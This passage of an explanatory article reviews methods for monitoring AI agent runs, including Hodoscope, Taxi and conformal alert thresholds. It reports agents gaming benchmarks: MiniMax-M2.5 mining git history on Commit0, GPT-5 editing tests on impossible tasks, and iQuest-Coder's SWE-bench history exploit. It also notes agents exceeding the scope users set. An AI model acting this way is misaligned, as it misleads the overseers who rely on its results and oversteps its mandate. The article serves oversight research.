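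Finding models that succeeded often enough was harder. Qwen2.5-7B completed only 3 of 50 airline tasks, so Naagarajan and Streif tested other models on arithmetic and financial questions, where a silent failure is a confident wrong answer. In seven such tests, the AUROC for activations ranged from 0.63 to 0.81. Activations beat text embeddings in six of the tests, but transcript length did at least as well as activations in three. On these tasks, averaging a run's three most unusual steps often worked better than using only the most unusual one, because a wrong answer tends to disturb several steps slightly.

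All the agents were open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, much weaker than the models that companies now use for demanding work. The strongest models are usually available only through a provider's interface, which doesn't expose activations. A retailer that rents such a model can still use tool errors and text, but these signals depend more on circumstances. If the retailer runs its own model, it can score a run from the activations in about a millisecond, because the agent has already computed them.

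The reference is also specific to one agent. Just making the agent's choices more random lowered the AUROC from 0.818 to 0.793, and refitting on new trusted runs raised it to 0.814. A different model would have different activations and would need its own trusted runs.

### Comparing two groups of runs

A distance from trusted runs can show that forty runs are odd, but not that all forty share a method. Hodoscope, the tool that Zhong and colleagues built, looks for such shared methods by comparing groups of runs. It works in five stages:

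1. It splits each run into actions. An action is one tool call and its result.
2. A language model summarises each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for why. It leaves out names of files, libraries and projects.
3. An embedding model turns each summary into a list of 3,072 numbers. A method called t-SNE then places the summaries on a flat map, so that similar actions lie close together.
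4. For each group, the tool estimates how densely its actions cover each part of the map, and subtracts the average density of the other groups.
5. It colours the map red where a group has more actions than the others. A reviewer clicks on points in the red areas to read the original actions.

With *K* groups, the difference for group *g* at point *p* is

Δ*g*(*p*) = *f*g(*p*) − (1/(*K* − 1)) Σ *f*g′(*p*)

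where *f*g is the density of group *g* and the sum covers all the other groups. If one group has a density of 0.30 at some point and two others have 0.02 and 0.04, the difference is 0.27.

Reviewers who prefer a list to a map can use a ranking that favours actions that have a large density difference and are far from those already listed. Without the second condition, the top of the list might be twenty copies of the same action.

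The summaries are meant to make actions cluster by what the agent does. Without them, refunds for kettles might form one cluster and refunds for coats another, whatever the agent did in each. Dar (2026), in *Taxi*, saw this effect in a different tool, where embeddings of unsummarised steps mostly clustered by what the code was about, such as database queries or web forms. However, the summaries lose details such as the amount of a refund.

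### What Hodoscope found

The tool's one new discovery concerned Commit0, a benchmark that removes most of a software project's code and tests whether an agent can write it again. *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index* (Neubig, 2026) explains that the agents received copies of the projects with their full history, so they could look up the original code. Zhong and colleagues compared 15 models and noticed that a cluster of history commands was unusually dense for one of them, MiniMax-M2.5.

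After the operators removed the history, that model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and its average running time rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds. Four other models lost about 12.5 points each, but their results are less conclusive. All the published scores are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests 16 tasks, so each of these models would have solved only two fewer, and some of that could be chance. Neubig blames the benchmark's setup for allowing the shortcut, not the model for using it.

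The other two experiments rediscovered known behaviours. One compared GPT-5's actions on ordinary programming tasks with its actions on versions that an agent could pass only by cheating. The map showed several separate clusters for the impossible tasks, including test edits and code written for special cases. The other experiment compared iQuest-Coder with four other models on SWE-bench and found the known history exploit, although the "git log" command accounted for only 79 of iQuest-Coder's 4,006 actions.

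The researchers measured the effort saved by counting how many actions a reviewer would read before reaching the first clear case of misbehaviour. The table gives averages over ten repetitions.

| Order in which the reviewer reads | Commit0 | Impossible tasks | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope's ranking | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| The same without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| The same without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
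| HDBSCAN | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

The researchers used HDBSCAN, a standard clustering method, to find actions that did not fit any cluster in the other groups. It did worse than Hodoscope even though they used the correct answers to help choose its main setting. This is probably because HDBSCAN treats a single odd action and a dense cluster of new behaviour the same way, whereas Hodoscope favours the cluster.

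Hodoscope reduced the reading effort by a factor of 6 to 23 compared with random reading. That probably overstates the reduction in practice, because the count includes only actions read from the group known to contain the misbehaviour. A reviewer of Commit0 would not have known which of the 15 models to look at, and reading four actions from each would have meant 60 in total. The history commands made up 17% of the misbehaving model's actions on Commit0, so even random reading found one quickly.

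Comparing the groups made a large difference only for the impossible tasks, where misbehaviour accounted for 1.1% of actions. In the other two cases, starting with the densest parts of a single group's map worked almost as well. The figures also hold only if the reviewer recognises misbehaviour on sight. The researchers did the case studies themselves, and each took less than ten minutes.

Processing the 11,855 actions in the SWE-bench comparison cost about $35, mostly for the summaries. At the same rate, processing the retailer's agent's roughly 18,000 tool calls a week would cost about $53. The cost could be lower still, because the agent's tool results are shorter than those of coding agents and cheaper models did nearly as well in the tests.

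### What the choice of groups decides

The comparison group determines which behaviour can stand out. Each comparison open to the retailer would reveal some faults and hide others.

| Comparison | What can stand out | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| New model and old model | Habits that came with the new model | Faults that both models have |
| This week and last week | A trick that customers have just discovered; a new product | Faults that began earlier |
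| One copy of the agent and the other nine | An outdated returns policy | Faults in the prompt that all ten share |
| Gift-card refunds and other refunds | Mishandled gift cards; steps that gift cards always need | Faults in refunds of every kind |

The map hides behaviour that is about equally common in both groups, because the tool subtracts one group's density from the other's. Suppose the old model invented a reason for approving a late refund in 20 of 3,000 refunds, and the new model does so equally often. The difference is close to zero, so that part of the map stays uncoloured. If the new model did it in 60 refunds, the area could turn red, provided the summaries mentioned the reason.

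When runs are compared with several other groups, behaviour that only some of those groups share stands out less but can still be seen. If seven of fourteen other models use a shortcut as often as the model under review, the difference is half what it would be if none did. This could have happened with Commit0. *hodoscope visualization for efficient human supervision* (2026) mentions that Claude Opus had also used the project history. The cluster stood out for MiniMax-M2.5 because that model used the history so much more.

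A comparison is easiest to interpret if the groups differ in only one factor, such as the model, the prompt or the type of task, as *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) recommends. The type of task is especially important to control. Dar compared four models that each checked the same 2,737 possible security flaws in software. The mix of actions was more similar between two different models working on the same flaw (0.58 on average, where 1 means identical) than between one model's runs on two different flaws (0.29).

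If the retailer compared a week of many returns with a quiet week, most of the red areas would show only refunds. It would do better to give both models the same stored requests, or at least to compare refunds with refunds.

### Clustering runs without a comparison group

Comparing groups of runs does not reveal faults that every group shares, so finding them requires a tool that displays all behaviour. Dar describes one such tool, Taxi, which sorts the steps of all runs into clusters of similar steps. In the simplest version, a language model reads a small sample from each cluster and names it, and people browse a list of the names and cluster sizes. Most steps need no language model, so the tool can process millions of them.

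Dar reports five faults that users found in this way in their own agents. A cluster of near-identical login failures led users to a single expired credential that affected many runs. Another cluster showed that a search tool had been reporting no matches for valid searches. The agents often finished their tasks by trying something else, so the outcomes did not reveal the fault. A third cluster contained steps in which agents had gone beyond the part of a system that a user had asked them to investigate.

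A comparison between two models would probably have missed the broken search tool, since both would have used it. But these are anecdotes, and Dar doesn't say how many clusters people read without finding anything, or which faults the clusters missed.

*Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoTraceGT, a tool that uses a language model to label what happens in each run and then group the labels into categories. The tool processes batches of runs until new batches add few new categories. The researchers tested it on three collections of failed runs for which human experts had already listed the types of failure.

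The tool's categories covered 74% to 91% of the types on the experts' lists. They also matched the experts' explanations for 58% to 88% of individual runs, as judged by a language model. Some categories were new, such as runs in which the agent announces a change of plan but never carries it out. However, all the runs had failed, so the test shows how well the tool sorts failures, not whether it would find 50 bad runs among 10,000.

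### Ranking runs or discovering behaviour

Measuring distance from trusted runs suits an operator deciding which runs to read today. It scores every run as soon as the run ends, and it can pick out a single bad run. It is also less prone to masking, because runs such as the sixty with the forum trick are not in the reference. Most alerts will still be false when failures are rare, so Naagarajan and Streif recommend using the scores to order runs for human review.

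Group comparison suits an operator who wants to know what kinds of behaviour a new model or prompt has introduced. Hodoscope would be a good choice for finding the sixty runs with the forum trick, if the retailer compared that week with the week before. It would be less suited to catching one mistaken refund, because behaviour in very few runs may not form a visible cluster, as Zhong and colleagues acknowledge. Clustering without a comparison group is more useful for faults present from the start, though it leaves people with more ordinary behaviour to read through.

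The retailer could compare groups of runs after each update and compare new runs with trusted ones every day. Once a reviewer has recognised a new kind of misbehaviour, a fixed rule or a language-model judge can look for further cases. Adding examples to a judge's instructions doesn't always help. Zhong and colleagues gave four judges six examples of cheating that they had found with Hodoscope. The AUROC of GPT-4o mini rose from 0.619 to 0.684, but that of GPT-5.4 mini, the best of the four, fell from 0.967 to 0.926. At a false alarm rate of 5%, GPT-5.4 mini caught 58% of the cheating runs, down from 86%. The researchers suspect that the examples made it focus on those tricks at the expense of others. The retailer should therefore test a judge on runs that reviewers have already checked, before and after changing its instructions.

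## Testing a detector when the test anomalies are poorly understood

To test a detector, the retailer needs runs that it already knows are normal or anomalous. Researchers usually get such cases by adapting a dataset made for another purpose. They choose one with several classes, such as benign and malignant tumours, call one class anomalous and remove most of its examples to make it rare. Then they measure how well the detector ranks that class above the others. They know which cases to count as anomalies, but not how those cases differ from the normal ones.

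*Benchmarking Unsupervised Outlier Detection with Realistic Synthetic Data* (Steinbuss and Böhm, 2020) compares two datasets of this kind. In one, the anomalies are malignant tumours, which lie far from the benign ones and fairly far from one another. In the other, they are satellite images of diseased trees, which lie very close to one another and to the images of other land. A detector with an AUROC of 0.95 on the tumours and 0.55 on the trees would average 0.75, the same as a detector that scored 0.75 on both. The retailer could not tell from the average which detector misses anomalies close to normal runs.

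Steinbuss and Böhm tested detectors on 19 real datasets, where an isolation forest and a nearest-neighbour detector did well on average. They then generated anomalies with ordinary values in every column but without the usual relationship between columns. On these, the isolation forest did little better than guessing, as did the nearest-neighbour detector when it used 100 neighbours. Local outlier factor (LOF) with five neighbours did best, although it had come last on anomalies scattered widely across the data. Someone who chose a detector by its average on the real datasets would probably have picked one that misses anomalies in the relationship between columns.

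### Difficulty, rarity and clusteredness

Testers can learn more from relabelled classes by measuring some of their properties and varying them. *Systematic Construction of Anomaly Detection Benchmarks from Real Data* (Emmott, Das and colleagues, 2013) turned 19 public datasets into 4,369 test sets that differed in three properties.

| Property | How they measured it | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | A classifier's estimate of the probability that the anomaly belongs to the normal class | Below 0.16 (easy) to above 0.5 (very hard) |
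| Rarity | Share of anomalies in the data | 0.1% to 10% |
| Clusteredness | Variance of the normal cases divided by variance of the anomalies | Below 0.25 (very scattered) to above 4 (very clustered) |

AUROC fell as the anomalies became harder to detect, more frequent and more clustered. A supplier's AUROC from data with 10% anomalies may therefore be lower than the retailer would get on its own log, which contains 0.5%. The supplier's precision will almost certainly be higher than the retailer would get.

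Averaged over all these conditions, the isolation forest was among the three best of six detectors on 17 of the 19 datasets, but it later failed on broken relationships between columns. Difficulty, rarity and clusteredness describe how demanding a test is, but two equally demanding tests can contain quite different anomalies.

Steinbuss and Böhm point out that the measure of clusteredness is also crude. If the anomalies form two tight groups far apart, their variance is large, so the formula counts them as scattered. A nearest-neighbour detector could still miss both groups, because each anomaly has close neighbours.

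Emmott, Das and colleagues (2015), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem*, add a fourth property, the share of columns unrelated to the anomalies. They note that without labels, a user can define a detector's task only by choosing its columns. Han and colleagues tested the effect of unrelated columns in *ADBench* by adding columns of random values, up to half as many as the dataset already had. The retailer could do the same with its own log. If a few random columns push known bad runs out of the top 200, it should also expect trouble from real columns that it added just in case.

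### A simple rule that came second

Röchner and colleagues give an example of what average results can hide. They wrote a detector that only counts extreme values. It scores each case by the share of its columns whose value is below the 5% quantile or above the 95% quantile of the training data. In the example log, the run for the customer with 40 returns has extreme values for steps, seconds and refund amount, so it would score 1 on those three columns. A lookup with four steps and 26 seconds would score 0.

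This rule and four established detectors were trained on normal cases only and compared on the *ADBench* datasets. The rule had the second-best average rank by AUROC, slightly ahead of a one-class support vector machine and two detectors based on neural networks, but the differences between its results and those of the other four were not statistically significant.

But the rule cannot find a point in the middle of a ring. If the normal cases form a ring on a chart of two columns, a case in the empty centre has a middling value in both. The retailer's log contains such a ring if it stores the hour as a position on a circle, which takes two columns. A run without a timestamp might get a zero in both columns, which would put it in the exact centre. The rule would give that run the lowest possible score, although a person looking at the chart would see it at once.

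This result may mean that the newer detectors are no better than counting extreme values, or that the anomalies in these datasets are mostly extreme values, which a simple rule is enough to detect. The average ranks can't show which explanation is right because nobody knows which types of anomaly the datasets contain.

Röchner and colleagues propose testing detectors within scenarios. A scenario is a group of applications with the same technical requirements, including the type and share of anomalies, the kind of data, the labels available, and whether the detector must respond in real time. The retailer's scenario would involve a table with categories and numbers, less than 1% anomalies, no labels, and a daily batch of results. It would include an insurer that checks claims under the same conditions, but not another retailer that blocks refunds in real time.

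The paper also gives reasonable arguments for broad benchmarks. They let researchers compare results, which would be difficult if every paper used its own scenario, and they make it harder for developers to report only the datasets on which their detector performs best. Röchner and colleagues acknowledge the risk of fragmentation, and would create a scenario only if it covered a minimum number of applications. They would also consider merging scenarios in which detectors perform alike.

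Their paper argues for choosing detectors by scenario but does not test whether this leads to better choices. There is no agreed list of scenarios yet. For now, a broad benchmark can help rule out detectors that do badly almost everywhere. To choose among the rest, the retailer has to run its own tests with anomalies of known types.

### Generating anomalies of a known type

The retailer can build such a test in five steps:

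1. List the bad or strange runs it knows about, and the harms it fears, and give each a type.
2. Fit a statistical model to normal runs.
3. Change one property of the model at a time to generate anomalies of each type.
4. Plant a few of them at a time in copies of a real log and run the detector.
5. Count the catches for each type, and compare them with what a trivial rule catches.

The second and third steps come from Steinbuss and Böhm. Han and colleagues extended them in *ADBench*. Both groups discard the original anomalies, whose types they don't know, and fit a model to the normal cases only. A common choice is a Gaussian mixture, which describes the data as several overlapping bell-shaped clouds. The retailer can then use *ADBench*'s methods to generate local, global, dependency and clustered anomalies.

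These recipes need care when applied to an agent's log. For clustered anomalies, *ADBench* multiplies the centres of the clouds by five, which has no effect on a centre at zero, so the retailer should check where the clouds lie after scaling its columns. The recipes can also produce impossible runs, such as one with 3.7 steps or one with two steps and 31 tool calls. Flagging such runs is not evidence that a detector can find a real fault.

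The recipes work only with numbers, so the retailer has to generate mixed-variable anomalies itself, for example by drawing the numbers of steps and seconds from the model for refunds but recording the task as a lookup. It can create unusual sequences by deleting, swapping or repeating steps in real runs, as Cho and colleagues did to test their state machines.

The size of each change is a setting that determines how hard the test is. Steinbuss and Böhm multiplied the variance of the clouds by five to get local anomalies, whereas the earlier work they followed used nine. The larger factor puts anomalies further out, where they are easier to find. Steinbuss and Böhm therefore place more weight on how detectors rank against one another than on the scores themselves. The retailer could generate anomalies at several distances and note where the detector starts to miss them.

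Some generated anomalies will land among normal runs, where no detector could tell them apart. Because the retailer knows both models, it can work out how many. Steinbuss and Böhm use this ratio:

*C*(*x*) = *ξ* *f*ₐ(*x*) / ((1 − *ξ*) *f*ₙ(*x*))

Here *f*ₐ(*x*) and *f*ₙ(*x*) are the densities of anomalies and normal runs at point *x*, and *ξ* is the share of anomalies. A value above 1 means a run at that point is more likely to be an anomaly than a normal run. If 0.5% of runs are anomalies, the value exceeds 1 only where the density of anomalies is more than 199 times that of normal runs. If only 70 of 100 generated anomalies have a value above 1, a detector that catches 60 of them is doing well.

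### Checking the model and planting the runs

A test's reliability depends on how well it models normal runs. Steinbuss and Böhm checked their models of normal data by training one classifier on real data and another on data in which generated cases replaced the normal ones. They then tested both on real cases. When Gaussian mixtures generated the normal cases, the median loss of accuracy from using them was close to zero, so they were good substitutes for real ones.

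This check requires labelled anomalies. The retailer could instead mix equal numbers of generated and real runs and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier is right much more than half the time, the model fails to reproduce some feature of real runs.

The runs used for fitting can also introduce errors. One of the supposedly normal cases in the tree dataset is a clear outlier. If the retailer fits its model to runs that include a repeated fault, the model will generate that fault as normal behaviour. It is therefore better to fit the model to trusted runs than to the whole log.

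Steinbuss and Böhm warn against simply adding generated anomalies to real data. Whether an anomaly is local depends on the normal cases around it, and in a real log the retailer can only estimate where those are. A lookup that the model places just outside the usual range may have thirty real neighbours. In their main tests, they therefore generated the normal cases as well.

The retailer still has a good reason to use its real log, because planted runs there compete for reviewers' attention with everything odd that customers and tools produce. It can use the fully generated log to test whether a detector can find a type of anomaly at all, and the real log to test whether the planted runs would reach a reviewer. But the test on the real log measures only recall. An alert on a run that nobody planted may be a false alarm or a genuine fault, so precision remains unknown until someone reads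 those runs.

The number of runs planted at once also matters. Twenty nearly identical runs can mask one another, in which case the test measures masking rather than how well the detector finds isolated anomalies. The retailer should plant runs one at a time to test for isolated anomalies, and in groups of different sizes to test for masking.

### A good average with a total miss

Suppose the retailer tests a nearest-neighbour detector that uses the task, the number of steps and the duration, with the task in plain one-hot coding. On the real log, 200 runs score above 1.8, which the retailer uses as the threshold. It then plants 200 anomalies of three types, one at a time. For comparison, it tries a rule that flags the 200 runs with the most steps.

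| Planted runs | Type | Number | Detector catches | 95% interval | Step rule catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very long or very slow | I | 100 | 100 (100%) | 96–100% | 58 |
| Six steps in six seconds | IV | 80 | 76 (95%) | 88–99% | 5 |
| Lookup with the steps and seconds of a refund | VI | 20 | 0 (0%) | 0–17% | 0 |
| All | | 200 | 176 (88%) | 83–92% | 63 |

The detector has a recall of 88% but misses every lookup that resembles a refund. With this coding, such a run scores only about 1.41 and can never score above 1.8. The detector therefore gives no protection to a retailer that fears its agent issues refunds during lookups.

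The average also depends on the mix of types, which the retailer chose. With 20 runs of the first type and 100 of the third, the same detector would catch 96 of 200, or 48%. Nobody knows the mix of types in a benchmark of relabelled classes.

AUROC would not reveal the problem either. If 300 of the 10,000 real runs score above 1.41, the detector's AUROC on the misplaced lookups is 0.97, even though none of them raises an alert. The retailer should therefore report how many planted runs of each type of anomaly pass the threshold.

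A detector with a true recall as high as 17% could, by chance, catch none of 20 planted runs. To show that recall is below 5%, the retailer would need about 72 misses and no catches. The intervals assume that the planted runs are independent. Twenty small variations on one run are closer to one test than to 20, so it is better to start from many different runs.

Splitting a small set of anomalies can also leave whole types out of the test. If the retailer has only five natural cases of some type and sets aside a random 30% of its log for testing, there is a 17% chance that the test includes none of them. Röchner and colleagues report that random subsets of some *ADBench* datasets miss whole types. They recommend bootstrapping, which repeats the calculation on many random resamples of the data, and running any detector that has random components several times.

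The last column of the table helps prevent another mistake, which is giving a detector too much credit for catching anomalies that a simple rule also catches. On long and slow runs, counting steps catches 58 of 100, so part of the detector's perfect score is easy to get. Emmott and colleagues likewise compared their detectors with a trivial solution. Run length is the obvious rule for agents, since by itself it separated many failed runs from successful ones in the tests of the trusted-run detector. The rule that counts extreme values is another good choice. If a detector does no better than such a rule on some type of anomaly, the retailer may as well use the rule for that type, because a reviewer can understand it.

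### When the last step is nearly always right

Trivial rules are even more important as baselines for monitors that identify the step at which a run went wrong. Naagarajan and Streif tested several such monitors on failed customer service runs, along with a rule that always picks the last step. On three sets of failures, the rule was right in 67%, 88% and 96% of cases, while their activation-based method was right in 31%, 53% and 12%. A GPT-4o judge also did worse than the rule on all three sets.

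The rule did so well because of how the researchers assigned the labels. They defined the decisive step as the one after which the agent can no longer reach the goal. To look for it, they replayed the run, applied the correct actions to the database as it stood after each step, and checked whether these still led to the right final state. For example, if an agent cancels the wrong booking and cannot restore it, replay identifies the cancellation as the decisive step.

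But many agents do nothing irreversible and just give up. The airline agent that handed its customer to a colleague, for example, could still have succeeded at any point. For these runs, the researchers labelled the step where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at or near the end. In a larger collection of 596 failures, replay confirmed a decisive step in only 66 (11%). It did so in 36% of the airline failures and 2% of the shop failures.

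The advantage disappeared when they scored only failures with a confirmed step. The best of three rules (first, middle or last step) was right in 44% of cases and random guessing in 43%. There were only 38 such failures, and guessing did well because the runs were short. Still, the result supports their explanation that the rule had been predicting the labelling convention.

The same convention explains much of the judges' poor performance. The GPT-4o judge tended to name an early cause, which would be reasonable under a different definition. Naagarajan and Streif gave another judge, Mistral-Small-24B, the same task with and without an explanation of the convention. The explanation raised its accuracy from 41% to 85% on one set of airline runs and from 5% to 31% on another. About three quarters of its earlier mistakes on the first set had therefore come only from not being told the convention,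 though even with the explanation it didn't beat the last-step rule.

They recommend reporting how far a method beats the best trivial rule:

gain = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best rule

The best rule is chosen on one half of the runs and its accuracy is measured on the other half, which keeps the comparison fair. On the airline runs where the last-step rule scored 88% and the activation-based method 53%, the method's gain over the rule is −35 percentage points.

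Some methods pass this test. On the automatically generated part of Who&When, the collection of failures in multi-agent systems, the best published method identifies the right step in 52% of runs, while always choosing the first step would be correct in 16%. But always choosing the second step would be correct in 26%, slightly more than the best method in the paper that introduced the collection. The retailer should therefore try several fixed positions before concluding that a monitor has any skill.

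A better definition doesn't remove all doubt. In another collection that Naagarajan and Streif examined, 81% of 143 runs contained more than one marked error, and about four on average, so choosing a single decisive step was partly a matter of judgement. Whether a coding agent's failure counted as beyond repair also depended on the test. Failures had a point of no return in 8% of cases when the official repair had to make the code pass, and in 52% when it only had to fit into the changed files.

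### Anomalies made by damaging good runs

A researcher can create failures at a known step instead of labelling natural ones. *TrajAD* started with 34,436 successful runs that a model had checked for sound reasoning, on tasks ranging from mathematics to web browsing. It changed one step in each, usually in the middle of the run, and had a language model continue from there. This produced 31,742 anomalous runs, each paired with its original in a dataset called TrajBench.

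In a third of the anomalies, a faulty thought or action makes the task fail. In another third, the agent wastes effort, for instance by looping. In the rest, it continues after the task has become impossible or been completed. Reviewers checked 500 cases and agreed with the assigned type in 96% and with the marked step in 95%. So the labels are mostly correct, which is an advantage over labels based on a convention about where agents give up.

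However, correctly labelled anomalies aren't necessarily typical. None of the three kinds covers an agent stopping too soon, which was the most common failure in Naagarajan and Streif's runs. Every anomaly also starts from a task that some agent had solved, which leaves out requests the agent can't handle from the start. Because each run contains a single planned error, the dataset can't be used to test whether a detector catches several small mistakes that add up, or a fault visible only across many runs.

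In each anomalous run, a language model wrote everything after the changed step, whereas the normal runs are originals. A detector could therefore score well by recognising the change in style rather than the error. One way to check is to cut some normal runs in the middle, have the same model complete them correctly, and see whether the detector flags them.

Position was a problem here too. In early tests, models named the right step in about 71.5% of cases, often without identifying what was wrong with it. The scoring was therefore changed to count an answer only if its description of the error also roughly matched the true one. By that standard, four general models scored between 3% and 9%, and the detector trained on TrajBench scored 54%.

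That detector learned from labelled anomalies, so its results are little evidence of how well label-free methods work, but the dataset could still be used to test them. The detector also did well on household-robot tasks when its training data contained none, with an F1 score of 0.83, against 0.84 when such tasks were included. This shows that it can handle a new kind of task, but not that it can handle natural failures, because the same procedure created the anomalies in both cases.

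For its own tests, the retailer could damage good runs in more ways. It could cut a run off before the refund and add a polite reply, to imitate an agent that gives up. It could make two minor changes far apart in a run, or make the same change in fifty runs on one evening. It should also keep the share of anomalies low. Half of the runs in TrajBench are anomalies, compared with about one in 200 in the example log.

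### Checking disagreements before counting errors

Even someone who plants anomalies by hand can mislabel them. In one of Foorthuis's simulated datasets, IPP appeared to miss two planted high-density anomalies because it ranked them low. Foorthuis examined the two cases and found that they were isolated. IPP is meant to rank isolated cases low, so it had ranked these correctly.

The same can easily happen in a real log. The retailer might plant a refund in an address-change run, expecting the combination to be rare, and find that the detector ignores it. If the log contains 90 genuine runs like it, because customers often ask for both at once, the planted run is not an anomaly. When a detector and a label disagree, it is therefore worth reading the run before counting the disagreement as an error.

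However, checking only the cases where the detector and the labels disagree biases the detector's score upward. Correcting wrong labels among the misses can only raise the score, while wrong labels that happen to agree with the detector stay in place. If the retailer compares two detectors but checks the misses of only one, that one gains an unfair advantage.

The retailer can limit this by having someone review the disputed runs from all detectors without knowing which detector flagged which run. These should include alerts on runs where nobody planted an anomaly, since some of them will be faults that were already in the log. The reviewer should also read a random sample of the cases where detectors and labels agree. Publishing the results from before and after the corrections lets others see how much the corrections changed them.

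### Planted and natural anomalies

Emmott and colleagues would object to much of this procedure. They require both the normal cases and the anomalies in a benchmark to come from real processes, because experience in machine learning shows that real data have peculiarities nobody thinks to simulate. A planted run can be strange only in ways that someone has imagined. Generating test data from a statistical model also favours detectors built on the same assumptions. Steinbuss and Böhm acknowledge that a detector based on their method of modelling dependencies would have an unfair advantage in finding the dependency anomalies they generate.

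Their own results support part of the objection. A classifier trained on their generated anomalies was much worse at recognising real anomalies than one trained on real ones. They expected this, because they wanted anomalies with clear characteristics rather than copies of natural ones. But if a detector catches 95% of planted runs, that is no reason to expect it to catch 95% of natural ones. They also acknowledge that the number of possible anomaly types is infinite, so a detector can pass every test in a table like the retailer's and still fail on a type missing from the table.

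Natural anomalies avoid these problems, but they are few, and when the detector misses one, the reason is unknown. Suppose complaints have led the retailer to 12 bad runs, and the detector catches five. Its recall is 42%, with an interval from 15% to 72%, and the retailer can learn very little from that about what to change.

The two kinds of test are much more informative together. If six of the seven missed runs are lookups that took as many steps and seconds as a refund, the retailer already knows the cause from the planted runs and can change how it codes the task. If the missed runs are long ones, the planted long runs must have been too extreme, and the retailer should generate new ones closer to those that customers complained about. If a missed run fits none of the planted types, the retailer should add a row for it to the table.

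How a natural case was found also affects what it can test. Customers complain about faults they notice and dislike, so complaints will rarely reveal a refund that was too generous. Cases found by an earlier detector favour new detectors that work the same way. The retailer should record the source of each case and report results separately for each source, as well as for each type.

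## Setting the alert threshold and estimating what is missed

The alert threshold is the detector score above which a person reviews a run. The retailer can choose a threshold that flags a known share of good runs, but without labelled failures it can't look for the one that best separates bad runs from good ones.

### A threshold from trusted runs

The retailer first decides what share of good runs it is willing to flag. It then scores its trusted runs and sets the threshold so that this share of them scores above it. Naagarajan and Streif set their detector's threshold this way, with a share of 10%, so failed runs don't affect the threshold.

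The threshold should be set using trusted runs that the detector was not fitted to. Detectors tend to give lower scores to the runs they were fitted to, so a threshold based on those runs would be too low, and too many new good runs would exceed it. With 2,000 trusted runs, the retailer could fit the detector to 1,000 and set the threshold with the other 1,000.

If the detector scores single steps, the threshold should come from the highest score in each trusted run, because false alarms add up over the steps of a run. They also add up across detectors, so five detectors that each flag 1% of good runs can together flag up to 5%.

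An agent that handles money may need an alert before the run ends. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), which monitors robots, gives each time step its own threshold, calculated from the scores of successful runs at that point. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) instead accumulates surprise over the steps with a cumulative sum, a classical method for detecting change. Its usual form is

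*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *a*)

Here *x*ₜ is the surprise at step *t*, and *a* is an allowance slightly above the usual surprise. With an allowance of 1.5, one step with a surprise of 3 raises the sum by 1.5, while six steps with a surprise of 2 raise it by 3. The sum can therefore reveal a run that is slightly odd for a long time, even if no single step is surprising enough to trigger an alert.

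### Conformal p-values

A conformal p-value turns the comparison with trusted runs into a probability. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, use a formula that, for scores that rise with strangeness, is

*p* = (1 + number of trusted runs that score at least as high) / (*n* + 1)

where *n* is the number of trusted runs set aside for the comparison. If four of 64 trusted runs score at least as high as a new run, its p-value is 5/65, or 7.7%.

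The formula works because a new good run is equally likely to take any of the 65 places in the combined ranking. A good run therefore has at most a 5% chance of getting a p-value of 5% or less. This is true of any detector, but a poor one will also give unremarkable p-values to bad runs. The formula assumes exchangeability, meaning that the trusted runs and the new good run could swap places without changing the statistics.

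With 64 trusted runs, even a run that scores above all of them gets a p-value of 1/65, or about 1.5%. Naagarajan and Streif had 64 successful runs in their main test, so an operator in their position could not set a false-alarm rate of 1%, which would take at least 99 trusted runs.

Even then, the rate holds only on average over many possible sets of trusted runs, and the retailer has just one. If it sets the threshold at the highest of 64 scores, there is one chance in 20 that more than 4.6% of good runs will exceed it. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is no higher than *α*, the retailer needs

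*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *α*)

This gives a minimum of 29 independent trusted runs for a false-alarm rate of 10%, 59 for 5% and 299 for 1%. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) describes a test on agents using a business website, in which only 23 independent groups of safe runs were available for setting thresholds. That was too few even for 10%, so the monitor raised no alarms. Gao rightly counts this as a failure to set a threshold, not as a false-alarm rate of zero.

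### When good runs stop resembling the trusted ones

Drift breaks exchangeability, so a threshold set before a model update may flag far more good runs than intended after it. Exchangeability can also fail without drift. For example, if the retailer learns the outcomes of simple refunds sooner than those of complicated ones, simple refunds will be overrepresented among its trusted runs.

Gao found a mismatch of this kind on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool results contain planted instructions. The monitors were trained on labelled examples, but their thresholds were set using only 100 safe cases. At a setting meant to keep false alarms below 10%, one monitor flagged 14 of the 75 safe test cases (18.7%) and another flagged 20.0%. Gao puts the probability of 14 or more false alarms at 0.17% if the test cases had resembled the 100 used to set the thresholds. The agent's code and the thresholds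 had not changed, but the tasks were different.

A single threshold can also spread false alarms unevenly across types of task. At the 5% setting, one of Gao's monitors flagged 2.7% of all safe cases but 14.3% of those involving the chat service Slack. The retailer might find that most of its false alerts involve refunds. Separate thresholds for each type of task would correct this, but each would need its own 299 trusted runs for a 1% false-alarm rate.

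*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* acknowledges that exchangeability holds only approximately when a robot attempts a new task. In that paper, successful runs had similar score patterns on familiar and new tasks, which is encouraging but has to be checked again for each system. The retailer can roughly check this by counting alerts. If a threshold meant to flag 1% of good runs flags 4% of all runs, either about 3% of runs are bad or the trusted runs are no longer representative. Reading a sample of the alerts should show which explanation is right.

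### Limiting the share of false alerts

A false-alarm rate is a share of good runs, but reviewers care more about the share of alerts that are false. The expected value of that share is the false discovery rate. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls it in three steps:

1. Sort the p-values of all *m* runs from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest *k* for which the *k*-th p-value is at most *αk*/*m*, where *α* is the false discovery rate the operator will accept.
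3. Flag the first *k* runs.

With 10,000 runs and a rate of 10%, a single run can pass alone only if its p-value is at most 0.1 × 1/10,000, or one in 100,000. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(*n* + 1), so the retailer would need about 100,000 trusted runs. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Beyond Validity*, state the general condition:

1/(*n* + 1) ≤ *αk*/*m*

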